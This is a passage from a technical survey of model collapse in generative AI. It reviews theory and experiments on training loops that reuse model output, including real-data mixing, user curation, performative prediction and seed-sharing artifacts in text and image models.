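V has a finite solution for any w above zero, and that solution goes to zero as n and m grow together. He and colleagues define collapse as an error that stays above some fixed level however large the samples are, so this loop does not collapse.

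The best weight on the real data depends on the ratio of real to synthetic data. With equal amounts, it is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and the error is 61.8% of what the newest real batch alone would give. Pooling all the data without weights is nearly as good, at 66.7%. With 100 synthetic examples for each real one, the best weight is about 0.095 and the error falls to 9.5% of the newest batch's, while pooling leaves it at about 50%. Synthetic data help in this loop because the previous model is the only remaining record of earlier real batches.

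The variance is harder to estimate than the mean. If w is at or below 1 − √((m − 1)/(m + 1)), which is about 1% when m = 100, the expected error of the variance is infinite. With a constant w, the error of both estimates eventually stops falling, because old real data drop out as fast as new data come in. Weighting requires the developer to tell real and synthetic examples apart, and He and colleagues point to watermarks and detection software for this.

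### One real data point per round

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), a physics paper with the same title as Foffano's article, studies exponential families, a class of models that includes bell curves, coin flips and Poisson counts. Each round, the model refits its parameters to M samples of its own and some samples from an outside source. The paper shows that a single outside sample per round can be enough to prevent collapse, even as M goes to infinity.

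A coin example shows why M does not matter. Suppose the true chance of heads is q and the model's current estimate is p. Each round, the model refits to M of its own flips and one real flip. The real flip pulls p towards q by about (q − p)/M, and the random error in the model's own flips moves p with variance p(1 − p)/M. Over M rounds, both effects become sizeable. A larger M slows them equally, so the real flips can offset the noise at any M. A real flip added only once would not do this, because the next round discards it.

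However, preventing collapse here means only that the model never gets permanently stuck. Jangjoo and colleagues derived the coin model's long-run distribution, which has mean q and variance q(1 − q)/(2m + 1). The model is therefore about as accurate as one fitted to 2m + 1 real flips, however many synthetic flips it has seen. With one real flip per round and a fair coin, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely in the long run. With one real flip per round and a true chance of heads of 10%, the model estimates that chance at below 1% about 46% of the time.

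Rare outcomes fare even worse. In the same formula, the model's most likely probability for an outcome is zero unless each round's real data contain an average of more than 0.5 occurrences of it. For a surname that makes up one in 10,000 words, each round would need more than 5,000 real words. The model eventually loses any outcome that the outside source never produces.

The result also depends on the type of model. In the Ising model, a physics model of interacting magnets, regularisation (a penalty on extreme parameter values) prevented collapse without any outside data. For Poisson counts, the mean still fell to zero under the penalty that Jangjoo and colleagues tried, until they added outside data. They note that large neural networks, which often have more parameters than data points, are in a very different regime from the one they analysed.

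### When real data keep arriving and nothing is lost

Unlike the data in these mix loops, old material on the web mostly stays online. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) models this with a pool that keeps everything. Each round adds new real data and output from the latest model, and the next model trains on the whole pool without separating the two. The fraction of each round's new data that is real is called α.

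Suppose a learner's distance from the true distribution shrinks like n^(−p) when it trains on n real samples alone. Wang and colleagues proved that, in a loop with real share α, the distance after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−min(p, α)), apart from a logarithmic factor when p and α are equal. If α is larger than p, the loop learns at the same rate as it would from real data alone. If α is smaller than p, the guaranteed rate is the slower t^(−α).

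The role of α is easiest to see with a learner that copies its pool perfectly, so that its distance from the truth equals the pool's. The pool's distance comes only from its synthetic part, so it is 1 − α times the average distance of all earlier models. If the distance falls like t^(−c), that average is 1/(1 − c) times the current distance. Then (1 − α)/(1 − c) must equal 1, which gives c = α. With α = 0 this is the ordinary accumulate loop, in which the distance stays below a ceiling but does not fall.

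Convergence at this rate can be too slow to be useful. For simple estimates, p is about one half, and if α is larger than that, halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. If α is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many, and if α is 0.01, about 10^30 times as many. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so a loop could do better, but simulations with a two-humped curve over 2,000 rounds broadly matched the predicted rates.

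The real data must also represent the right population. If they always come from one biased source, the loop converges to the biased distribution at the same rates. If the bias shrinks over the rounds like t^(−q), the smallest of p, q and α sets the rate of convergence. Improving data collection can therefore correct an early bias, but only as fast as the new data arrive and improve.

The proof assumes that the learner's error goes to zero as data grow, at a uniform rate over a class of distributions. It therefore doesn't cover persistent distortions, such as those from sampling at a low temperature. Wang and colleagues also point out that likelihood and cross-entropy, the usual training objectives for language models, do not directly meet their conditions. Their theory leaves out the selection and editing that happen before model output reaches the web.

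### When a model's own output returns as evidence

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) uses a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024, instead of probability distributions. An adversary secretly picks a language, an infinite set of valid strings, from a class of languages that the generator knows. The adversary reveals valid strings one at a time, and the generator answers each with a string of its own. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, all its answers are valid and new. In the replay version, the adversary may also show the generator its own earlier answers, including invalid ones, without saying which strings are replays.

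Replay does no harm when some fixed number of examples is enough for every language in the class. The generator repeats the first example until it has seen that many distinct strings. Its only output until then is a valid string, so replays cannot mislead it.

Replay causes a problem when the number of examples needed differs between languages. Suppose one possible language contains all positive whole numbers, and a generator needs d examples to succeed on it. Another contains 1 to d, zero and all negative whole numbers. The adversary shows 1 to d and then repeats whatever the generator answers. If the first language is the true one, the generator must now produce new positive numbers. But the same sequence could come from the second language, with the numbers above d being the generator's own mistakes repeated back to it. No generator can therefore meet its guarantee for both languages,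 although one could without replay.

Racca and colleagues also studied a weaker guarantee, in which the adversary must eventually reveal every valid string and the generator may take as long as it needs. Under this guarantee, replay is harmless for any class whose languages can be put in a numbered list. Their algorithm, Witness Protection, avoids generating strings that would distinguish one candidate language from another, so if such a string appears among the examples, it must be genuine. For some larger classes, however, a single replayed example makes success impossible. If the generator must produce a whole language at each step instead of one string, replay can make it fail even when the class is finite.

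A generator can succeed in this game without variety, for example by producing only longer and longer versions of one valid sentence, even though it has then lost almost the entire tail of the distribution. The negative results are therefore more informative about model collapse than the positive ones. They describe a failure in which a model treats its own guesses as facts about the world. Averaging errors over samples does not capture this failure.

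### What the positive results assume

All the loops that avoid collapse contain data independent of the model, and the researchers assume that independence. Gerstgrasser's group assumes that the original corpus is real. The He and Wang groups assume that fresh samples come from a source the model has not affected. The weighting schemes also require the developer to know which examples are real, and Witness Protection requires a complete record of the generator's past answers.

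A small mistake about the share of real data can make a developer greatly underestimate how much training is needed. Suppose a developer believes that 10% of incoming data are real, but half of those are unrecognised model output. The true share is 5%, and under Wang's rate, halving the error takes about a million times the current number of rounds instead of about a thousand times. A developer can make the same mistake with messages from a model's own users by counting model output in them as real data.

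Collapse is thus inevitable in loops that discard their initial independent data and never receive more. Loops that keep such data or continue to receive it can avoid some kinds of collapse, as the table shows.

| Result | Loop | Meaning of collapse | Assumption about real data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues; Seddik and colleagues | Replace | Output narrows to a single outcome or value | Present in the first round only | Certain in the long run |
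| Gerstgrasser and colleagues; Dey and Donoho | Accumulate | Error grows without limit | The original data stay in the pool | Avoided; error at most π²/6 times the first model's |
| Seddik and colleagues | Mix, fixed real data | Growing distance from the first model | The same examples return every round | Distance bounded; guaranteed small if synthetic data are scarce |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Mix, fixed real data | Loss of stability over rounds | A fixed set makes up a large enough share | Avoided if the synthetic share is small |
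| *Strong Model Collapse* | Real data with some synthetic data | More data stops helping | Real data may be the large majority | Possible even with a small synthetic share |
| He and colleagues | Mix, new real data each round | Error stays above a fixed level however large the samples | New real examples that the developer can identify | Avoided if real data get enough weight |
| Jangjoo and colleagues | Mix, new real data each round | Model gets stuck on a few outcomes | At least one outside example per round | Often avoided, but accuracy depends on the number of real examples |
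| Wang and colleagues | Accumulate, new real data each round | Failure to converge to the true distribution | A constant share of what arrives | Avoided, but slowly if the share is small |
| Racca and colleagues | Replay of past answers | Failure to keep producing valid new strings | Genuine examples, not marked as such | Depends on the class of languages and the guarantee |

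## Theory of loops in which users choose and are changed

When people use a model, they pick some of its outputs over others, and using it changes what they write and want. The accumulation theorems and the other results on real data leave out both effects. Selection is easier to analyse on its own, assuming that users' tastes stay fixed.

### How choosing reweights the model

Midjourney, an image generator, answers each request with four pictures, and the user picks one to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB contains only enlarged pictures, so a model that trains on it learns from what users chose. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed loops of this kind. In each round the generator produces K candidates, and a user picks candidate x with a probability proportional to e^(r(x)). The reward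 r(x) is a number for how much users like x. The next generator trains on the picks alone and copies their distribution perfectly. When K is large, the update is

p_next(x) = p(x) · e^(r(x)) / A

where A is the average of e^(r) over the current model's outputs. An output that users like more than average gains share in every round, and the gains compound.

Suppose a generator produces equal numbers of pictures in a plain style and an ornate style, and users favour the plain one at odds of 1.2 to 1, so a user who sees one of each picks the plain picture only about 55% of the time. If users choose from many candidates, each round of retraining on their choices multiplies the odds of the plain style by 1.2. After 20 rounds the odds are 1.2^20, or about 38 to 1, and the plain style makes up about 97% of the output. The chance that two pictures differ in style has dropped from 50% to 5%. Fewer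 candidates slow this down, because users often see no alternative to the common style. After 20 rounds, the plain style reaches about 94% with four candidates per choice and 86% with two.

As with a low sampling temperature, a larger training set does not help. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^(r) rises in each round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^(r), divided by the highest possible value of e^(r). In the first round of the example, with many candidates, the guaranteed rise is 0.0083 and the actual rise is 0.0091. This average can keep rising only while outputs differ in how much users like them. In the limit, only the best-liked outputs remain, in the same relative proportions as at the start.

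Curation can also rescue rare cases. A style that starts at one picture in 10,000 and has the same 1.2 to 1 advantage over everything else would reach half the output after about 51 rounds, if random sampling didn't remove it first. But curation rescues only the rare cases that users prefer, and it cannot create anything that the first model never produced.

Real data limit the effect. If half of each training set is real data with equal shares of the two styles, the plain style settles at about 54%. It settles at 77% with 10% real data and at 97% with 1%. Ferbach and colleagues proved a general bound on how far such a loop can move from its reference data. When users choose between two candidates, the bound holds if less than half the training data are synthetic. When they choose among four, it holds if less than a quarter are.

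The group tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier in place of users. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator produced almost only airplanes after ten rounds of training on selected pictures alone.

### Preference learning or convergence on errors

These results can be read as showing that the loop does what developers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for fitting assistants to people's ratings, a developer maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues showed that t rounds of curation with many candidates give exactly the distribution that RLHF gives with a penalty weight of 1/t. Curation does this without a separate reward model or the rejected outputs. A developer whose model sometimes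 writes gibberish would be glad to see the share of gibberish shrink by a constant factor every round, and few people would call that collapse.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* that some selection is necessary. They draw on a theorem about chains of Bayesian learners, each of which learns from the previous one's output. Such chains converge to the learners' prior, the assumptions they held before seeing any data. Without selection, a model in a self-consuming loop therefore drifts toward its own biases. In human languages, the need to be understood counters this drift, and Guo and colleagues argue that selecting text by how well it serves a task can do the same for a model.

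The other reading is that the loop converges on whatever the selection signal rewards, errors included. The update formula has no term for truth or usefulness. If users pick a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one at odds of 1.2 to 1, the wrong answer's share grows from 50% to 97% as quickly as the plain style's did. A signal can also reward something nobody intended. In a second CIFAR-10 experiment, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded pictures for the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the class proportions became increasingly uneven. When every round included real data, the proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. But Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found that a limited amount of real data did not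 protect a loop from users who chose maliciously.

Both readings rely on the same theorem but differ on whether r measures what people want. The theorem takes r as given, so it doesn't answer this, and the answer depends on what judges the outputs. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compares a fixed outside check, such as whether a program compiles, with the model scoring its own programs. In both cases, the next model learns the old probabilities, multiplied by each program's chance of acceptance and rescaled. If the model comes to accept everything it tends to write, that chance is the same for every program and cancels out. The loop then behaves as if there were no selection, even though the recorded pass rate is high. In one experiment, the model's acceptance scores rose while its programs solved fewer benchmark problems. Outside checks didn't prevent decline either.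 Every loop tested ended below its starting point, and a compile check accepts many wrong programs.

An RLHF developer also sets the penalty weight once, whereas in a loop without real data the weight falls by itself with each update, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on. An assistant that updates every night would reach 1/20 in less than three weeks. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop updating, even if the signal is good.

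### Stable points and optimal points

In the loops described so far, users' tastes stay fixed. The theory of models that change the people they learn from began with predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The performative risk of that model is its expected loss on D(θ).

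This gives two notions of a good model. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own deployment would produce.

An example from their paper shows the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one. A biased coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μ + εθ, where θ is the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 0.5 and εθ is the forecast's effect on the coin. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. If the developer starts with a forecast of 70%, the chance of heads becomes 74%. Retraining gives a forecast of 74%, which moves the chance to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where the forecast is stable and exactly right. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest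 expected squared error, is 83%, and the coin then lands heads 77% of the time. This forecast is six or seven points too high, but its expected squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point, because the higher forecast makes heads more likely and the coin easier to predict.

"Optimal" here means best for whoever deploys the model. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, which fits a model to people as they are, from steering, which changes people so that the model does better. The optimal forecast in the coin example does some of both. *Performative Power* (2022) links a firm's ability to steer to its power over the people who use its service. A firm with little of this power has to rely on learning, while a dominant one can lower its model's loss by steering its users.

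Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if changes in the model shift the data weakly enough, relative to how sharply the loss rises away from the best model. Otherwise, retraining can cycle. For example, if any forecast below one half causes the event and any higher forecast prevents it, the retrained forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

They also showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when a model's effect on the data is small enough and the loss is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found that this guarantee can be too weak to be useful. In a version of their counterexample, the outcome z is always 0.75θ and the loss is θ²/2 − θz, so the performative risk is −0.25θ². Lower risk is better, and a developer who starts at θ = 1 has a risk of −0.25. Each time the developer retrains,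 choosing the best model for the latest data multiplies θ by 0.75. The first round raises the risk to −0.14, and further rounds bring θ toward 0, which is stable but has the highest risk of any model.

Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed without learning whether the ideas hold up outside it. An assistant would be stable if retraining it on its users' messages changed nothing. That could happen because the assistant has learned what its users want, or because the users have come to want what it offers.

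The original theory assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data both times, which isn't true of people with habits. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) therefore lets the response depend on the population's current state as well as on the model, and gives conditions under which retraining still converges.

### When tastes and model move together

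In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) combine the two strands. Users choose among candidates as in the earlier curation model, but after every round their preferences also move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's output. Without real data, the loop can end with the model producing only one output, which users have come to prefer. Any output can be the one that remains, depending on where the model and the users started. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". Their theorem covers only the final stage of this process. For categories with unrelated features, it requires that the leading category already make up more than seven eighths of the output and that users' preferences already be close to it.

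With enough real data in every round, the loop has only one end state, whatever its starting point. The proof's condition is very strict, though. Even if users hardly distinguished between outputs, the synthetic share of each training set would have to be below a sixth. At the sharpness of choice used in the group's main experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion. Those experiments stayed stable with 10% synthetic data, so the proof requires far more real data than necessary, and nobody has a formula for the true threshold.

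Those experiments ran for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, again with a classifier instead of people. When the simulated users began with a preference for airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% of the output, and when they began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate. With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to even both times. But β was only 0.01, so after 20 rounds the preferences kept 82% of their starting value. The main runs therefore show the loop amplifying a nearly fixed preference more than they show it changing users. Other values of β mainly altered how fast preferences moved.

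The choice of real data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues set a goal of at least 8% each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Training sets with half real data and equal numbers of every class left the four at 5.9% to 7.7%. A selection that favoured the rare classes met the goal with only a third of the data real, but cost slightly more because the group had priced rare pictures higher.

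Their users have no views of their own to return to. Real data hold the model in place, but in the end state the users' preferences match the model's output completely. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writing style with a similar pair of equations, in which each author's style moves part of the way towards one shaped by the assistant, and the assistant's style moves part of the way towards the authors' style.

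### A small model of mutual influence

The following model is an illustration made for this text and does not come from the literature. It gives users an independent anchor. Let m be the share of the assistant's emails that end with a certain stock phrase, u the share of its users' own emails that do, and h the share that there would be if they had never used the assistant. Each round,

m_next = m + L(u − m) + s

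u_next = u + a(m − u) + b(h − u)

The model learns from its users at rate L. The constant push s might come from raters who like the phrase or from a low sampling temperature. Users pick up the assistant's habits at rate a and return to their own at rate b.

At rest, when nothing changes from one round to the next, the first equation gives m − u = s/L and the second gives u − h = a(m − u)/b = as/(Lb). If L = 0.3, s = 0.03, a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the gap between model and users is 0.1, and the users have moved by 0.2. For example, if people would have used the phrase in 20% of their emails without the assistant, they now use it in 40%, and the assistant uses it in 50%. A developer who compares the model with its users' latest emails sees a gap of ten percentage points, although the model is thirty points from where people would have been without it.

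The gap also settles long before the users do. Starting from m = u = h, the gap reaches 0.079 after ten rounds, most of its final size, while users have moved by only 0.049. After 50 rounds the gap has grown only to 0.095, but users have moved by 0.165. Someone who watched only the gap would wrongly conclude after two weeks of nightly updates that the system had almost settled.

The resting gap also does not depend on b, the rate at which people return to their own habits. Halving b to 0.025 doubles the users' shift to 0.4 and leaves the gap at 0.1. If b is zero and the push remains, the gap is smaller, at 0.075, but model and users both move by 0.0075 every round indefinitely. Faster learning does help here. Doubling L halves both the gap and the shift, because the model then follows its users more closely and the push has less effect.

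With neither a push nor an anchor (s = 0 and b = 0), the model and its users converge to the same value. At these rates, that value is a quarter of the model's starting value plus three quarters of the users', so a model that starts at 60% and users who start at 20% both end at 30%. They stay at any value they share, so a single faulty update that raised m by 0.1 would leave both permanently 0.025 higher. With an anchor and no push, both would return to h from any starting point.

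Independent data in the training set can also serve as an anchor. Suppose half of the model's training data comes from people at h who have never used it. With b = 0.05, the users' shift falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the gap from 0.1 to 0.05. If b is zero, the shift is 0.2 and the gap is zero. Users and assistant then agree completely, as in the model of Wei and colleagues, so comparing them would not reveal that users have moved.

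The loop behaves very differently when users judge by a fixed standard. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that deploys a guess, receives a case on which the guess is wrong, and tries again. Suppose the task is to find one special item among n. An adversary can always return the guessed item as the error, which rules out only that item, so the search may take n − 1 rounds. If the case is instead chosen at random from those on which the guess and the truth disagree, it is the right item half the time, and the learner needs about two rounds on average.

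Braverman and colleagues proved that for a broad family of such replies, the expected number of rounds grows in proportion to a standard measure of how complex the possible answers are. If users only flag an answer as wrong, the number can be larger by a factor of about k log k, where k is the number of possible answers to each question. The guarantee assumes that the target stays the same while the learner looks for it. In the email model, this means that users correct the assistant according to h and their own habits do not change.

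### What these models leave out

The email model has one value of u for everyone, and Wei and colleagues use one set of preferences for the whole population, but differences among users can change the result. Suppose that, in the example with two styles, 54.5% of users always want plain pictures and 45.5% always want ornate ones. With two candidates per choice, the loop runs exactly as before and the plain style eventually takes over, because many users who want ornate pictures see two plain ones. The plain share settles at 64% with three candidates, at 58% with four, and at 54.5% with very many, because everyone then finds what they want. More candidates speed up the narrowing when every user has the same slight preference, but prevent it when users firmly disagree. Records of choices between a plain picture and an ornate one look the same in both cases.

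People also differ in how easily a model influences them. Brown and colleagues include groups that respond to a new model at different speeds. In the email model, if half of the users never adopt the assistant's habits (a = 0), the other half shift by 0.1 instead of 0.2. The assistant ends up 0.15 away from those who did not change and 0.05 away from those who did, so the average gap is still 0.1. The people in the data may also differ from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) identifies a worst case in which existing users fulfil a model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

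The curation models also leave out new topics. They start from a fixed list of possible outputs, whereas real users bring up things that no earlier model was trained on. New topics could keep a loop from closing, but the anchor may also be weakest on them, because someone who first hears of a subject from an assistant has no earlier opinion of it to return to.

Finally, the world changes for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the response to a model to vary over time and compares the learner with a moving target instead of a fixed one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. In the email model, an outside event would be a change in h. If the phrase became fashionable for reasons unrelated to the assistant, h would rise, users would write the phrase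 more often, and the model would learn to do the same. The records would show users and the assistant increasingly using the phrase, just as they would if the assistant had spread it. To tell which had happened, a developer would need to know how often people who do not use the assistant write the phrase.

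## Experiments with successive models trained on model output

Most of the theorems treat a model as a table of frequencies, a bell curve or a straight-line fit. Neural networks make other errors, and text generation involves settings that the proofs leave out. Researchers have therefore run training loops in practice, mostly with small models and for three to about twenty rounds.

### The Nature experiment

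Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters that Meta had released, on wikitext2, the collection of Wikipedia text that Suresh's group also used. They then measured its perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where lower is better. Fine-tuning reduced perplexity from 115 to 34, which means that the fine-tuned model was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones.

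To make the next training set, the researchers cut the original text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this artificial dataset, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process up to the ninth generation. They ran the whole chain five times with different random seeds. Two features of the design should have softened the damage. Every prompt was real Wikipedia text, so a model without errors would have reproduced the original dataset, and at each step the researchers carried forward the version that did best on real validation text.

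In one setting, each model trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and the loop kept none of the original training text. The paper reports the drop in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". If this means an increase over 34, the later models scored roughly 54 to 62, which fits the scale of the published graph. They still predicted Wikipedia far better than the untuned model, so they had learned something from the generated text. In the other setting, every generation also received a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. These models trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the smaller drop may not be due to the original data alone.

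The group also used the first model to measure how probable each generation's text was. Most of the text became more predictable over time, as the loss of the tail implies. But each generation also wrote some sequences that the first model would hardly ever have produced, and later models learned these new errors. Given a prompt about how masons built medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, the fifth generation with a long list of languages, and the ninth with jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

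Text like the jackrabbit passage is highly repetitive, so the researchers tested whether repetition was the cause. They penalised repeated phrases during generation, with a penalty of 2.0, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. The models produced poorer continuations to avoid repetition, and the next models learned from those. The test rules out repetition as the only cause, but the penalty itself distorted the training text.

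The experiment used five-way beam search to generate text, which limits what it can show about ordinary sampling. Beam search keeps the five most probable partial continuations at every step and returns the most probable one at the end. Nothing in it is random, so the experiment does not test the theorem about finite samples. Beam search is closer to sampling at a very low temperature, where theory predicts fast narrowing however large the dataset. The model and the dataset were also small, and the harsher setting discarded all earlier data each round. Shumailov's group decided against a larger run because of the energy it would use. The experiment establishes that a neural language model can degrade badly within nine rounds under these conditions. It does not show how fast a large model would degrade if it sampled normally and trained on a mixed corpus.

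### When the sampler repeats itself

Loops that do sample at random can also fill up with repeated phrases, and the software may be part of the reason. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced the effect to vLLM, a program that many researchers use to generate text in bulk. To choose the next token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and picks the token with the highest result, so a small number favours a token. If the user sets one seed (the number that starts the random generator) for a whole batch, every request in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same step. Using the same seed for the next model generation produces the same numbers again.

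Averaged over the other tokens' draws, a token with probability p and draw x is chosen with probability e^(−x(1−p)/p). Suppose a token has a probability of 10% in many requests. A draw of 0.5 gives it about a 1% chance of being chosen, and a draw of 0.05 gives it 64%. The average over all possible draws is exactly 10%, so inspecting one request can't reveal the fault. But if the whole batch shares a draw of 0.05, the token appears in roughly 64% of it, and the next model learns to give the token a higher probability. If that probability rises to 20% and the same draw recurs, the token is chosen 82% of the time.

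Liu and Han tested this on eight public models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, a model continued 4,200 short prefixes of Wikipedia paragraphs, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. The fraction of four-word sequences that were distinct began at 0.98 or higher. After three generations, the fractions for two of the models were as follows.

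| Seed setting | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for the batch, the same every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One seed for the batch, new every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| A separate seed per request, the same every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| A separate seed per request, new every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Only the combination of shared and returning draws caused the fast loss. It lowered the scores of seven of the eight models to between 0.045 and 0.38, but those seven stayed at 0.98 or above with independent seeds. Some of the damage was in the weights by the third generation. When the researchers gave that generation's StableLM-2 model independent seeds, its score recovered to 0.82, but one phrase still opened 46% of its samples. The fast loss did not appear at a temperature of 0.7.

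The finding casts doubt on some earlier results, but nobody knows how many. Liu and Han found the same pattern in one peer-reviewed pipeline, which Kazdan, Schaeffer and others had used to fine-tune Gemma-2-27B. In one released dataset, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. The audit does not show how much this repetition affected the paper's conclusions. The objection does not apply to the Nature experiment, which used beam search, a method that makes no random draws.

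The models still degraded when the seeds were independent. Five of the eight drifted slowly, with perplexity rising by between a third and a factor of two over three generations. The other three became incoherent. One of these, Granite-3.3-2B, was writing brackets and punctuation by the third generation, but its score for distinct sequences stayed near 1 because the incoherent outputs differed from one another. Most settings were run only once, so the differences between models are less certain than the difference between seed settings.

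### Images that turn into copies

Image generators lose both quality and variety when trained in a loop on their own output. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) summarizes experiments by Alemohammad's group in which precision and recall both fell over successive generations of models. Precision reflects how much the generated images look like real ones, and recall reflects how much of the real variety they cover.

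In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined how the output of diffusion models narrows. They trained a model of about 16 million parameters from scratch in each round, starting with up to 32,768 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and measured the distance from each generated picture to the most similar one in its training set. Early models produced new pictures, but within several rounds the models only reproduced their training data. The distance shrank almost exponentially, though more slowly for larger datasets. With only 1,024 starting images, even the first model copied its training data.

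The training set stayed the same size between rounds, but the generated pictures in it gathered in many tight clusters, while the area that the clusters covered stayed roughly the same. A set of near-duplicates holds less information than a varied set of the same size, and a network can memorise it more easily. The estimated entropy of each training set, which measures how spread out its points are locally, correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the copying distance. Overall variance was a much poorer predictor. Shi's group does not explain why the clusters form, and a correlation across rounds of the same loop cannot establish that the clusters cause the copying.

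The group then tried to break up the clusters. From the pool of all real and generated images so far, it chose a training set by repeatedly adding the image farthest from those already chosen. After eight rounds, this method gave an FID (a standard measure of distance between generated and real images) of 44.7, compared with 75.7 for random selection from the pool. Much of the gain probably came from real data. On a set of faces, real images lay at the edges of the collapsed clusters, so the method filled 65% of the eighth training set with real photographs, compared with 12.5% under random selection. It used no labels to identify which images were real.

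Guidance, a common setting that pushes a picture towards what is typical of the requested class, made the images clearer but less varied as the loop continued. In an experiment with handwritten digits, images of the same digit soon became nearly identical, even with modest guidance. After eight rounds, the FID (lower is better) was 66.2 with guidance alone and 22.4 when the researchers added their selection method.

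### Replacing and accumulating compared

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether keeping old data protects a training loop from collapse. On three kinds of data, they compared replacing the old data with each new model's output against adding the output to the old data. For text, they trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, which contains 470 million tokens of very simple children's stories. They trained each generation from scratch, so no shared pre-trained model could keep the generations similar. After each round, the latest model generated a new set of stories as large as the original.

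With replacement, the error on held-out stories rose for all four model sizes at both sampling temperatures, 0.3 and 1.0, and it rose faster at 0.3. With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. The samples show the same difference. A 125-million-parameter model in the third round of accumulation wrote an ordinary story about a crab finding a shell. By the eighth round of replacement, a model of the same size produced words such as "possibilitant".

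Accumulation also gives later models more data and more training steps, so the group added a control that discarded the old data but let the synthetic set grow to the size accumulation would have reached. Performance still declined, though more slowly, which indicates that the quantity of data helped but the original stories mattered too. Varying how long the first model trained made no significant difference, which suggests that a poor first model did not cause the decline.

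Starting from 40,000 examples, the group trained a model for eight rounds to propose three-dimensional shapes of drug compounds. Replacing the data raised the error mostly in the first round on synthetic data, and the error hardly changed after that. Accumulating data kept the error roughly constant throughout.

The results on images of faces were less reassuring. The group trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it, on about 200,000 photographs of faces. With replacement, the models ended up producing nearly the same face every time. Accumulation slowed this considerably, but the error kept rising, and the later models no longer produced details such as glasses and accessories. They still varied larger features, such as whether a face looked male or female. Tail loss therefore occurred even though the loop was avoiding collapse by the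 group's definition. The group also cites work by Martínez and others in which a different architecture, trained on a much smaller image dataset, deteriorated quickly even with accumulation, but it does not explain the discrepancy.

The text experiment used TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote at a kindergarten reading level. The "real" data in this loop were therefore synthetic, and they contained few rare words or facts that a model could lose. The average error on these stories is weak evidence of how the loop would affect a corpus that includes obscure surnames.

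### What disappears from language first

The loss of rare material is clearer when researchers count kinds of sentences. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) tracked several measures of variety in training loops on tasks that included writing stories. Most measures declined, and syntactic variety declined most. The study concludes that synthetic training data affect form more than content. In abstracts, a more constrained kind of text, syntactic variety held up for a while and then fell below that of human writers.

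Perplexity fell over the rounds in that study but rose in the Nature experiment. The two results need not conflict, because in the Nature experiment perplexity rose on real text but fell for most of the generated text when the original model scored it. A fall in perplexity can therefore accompany collapse, and interpreting the scores requires knowing which model scored which text.

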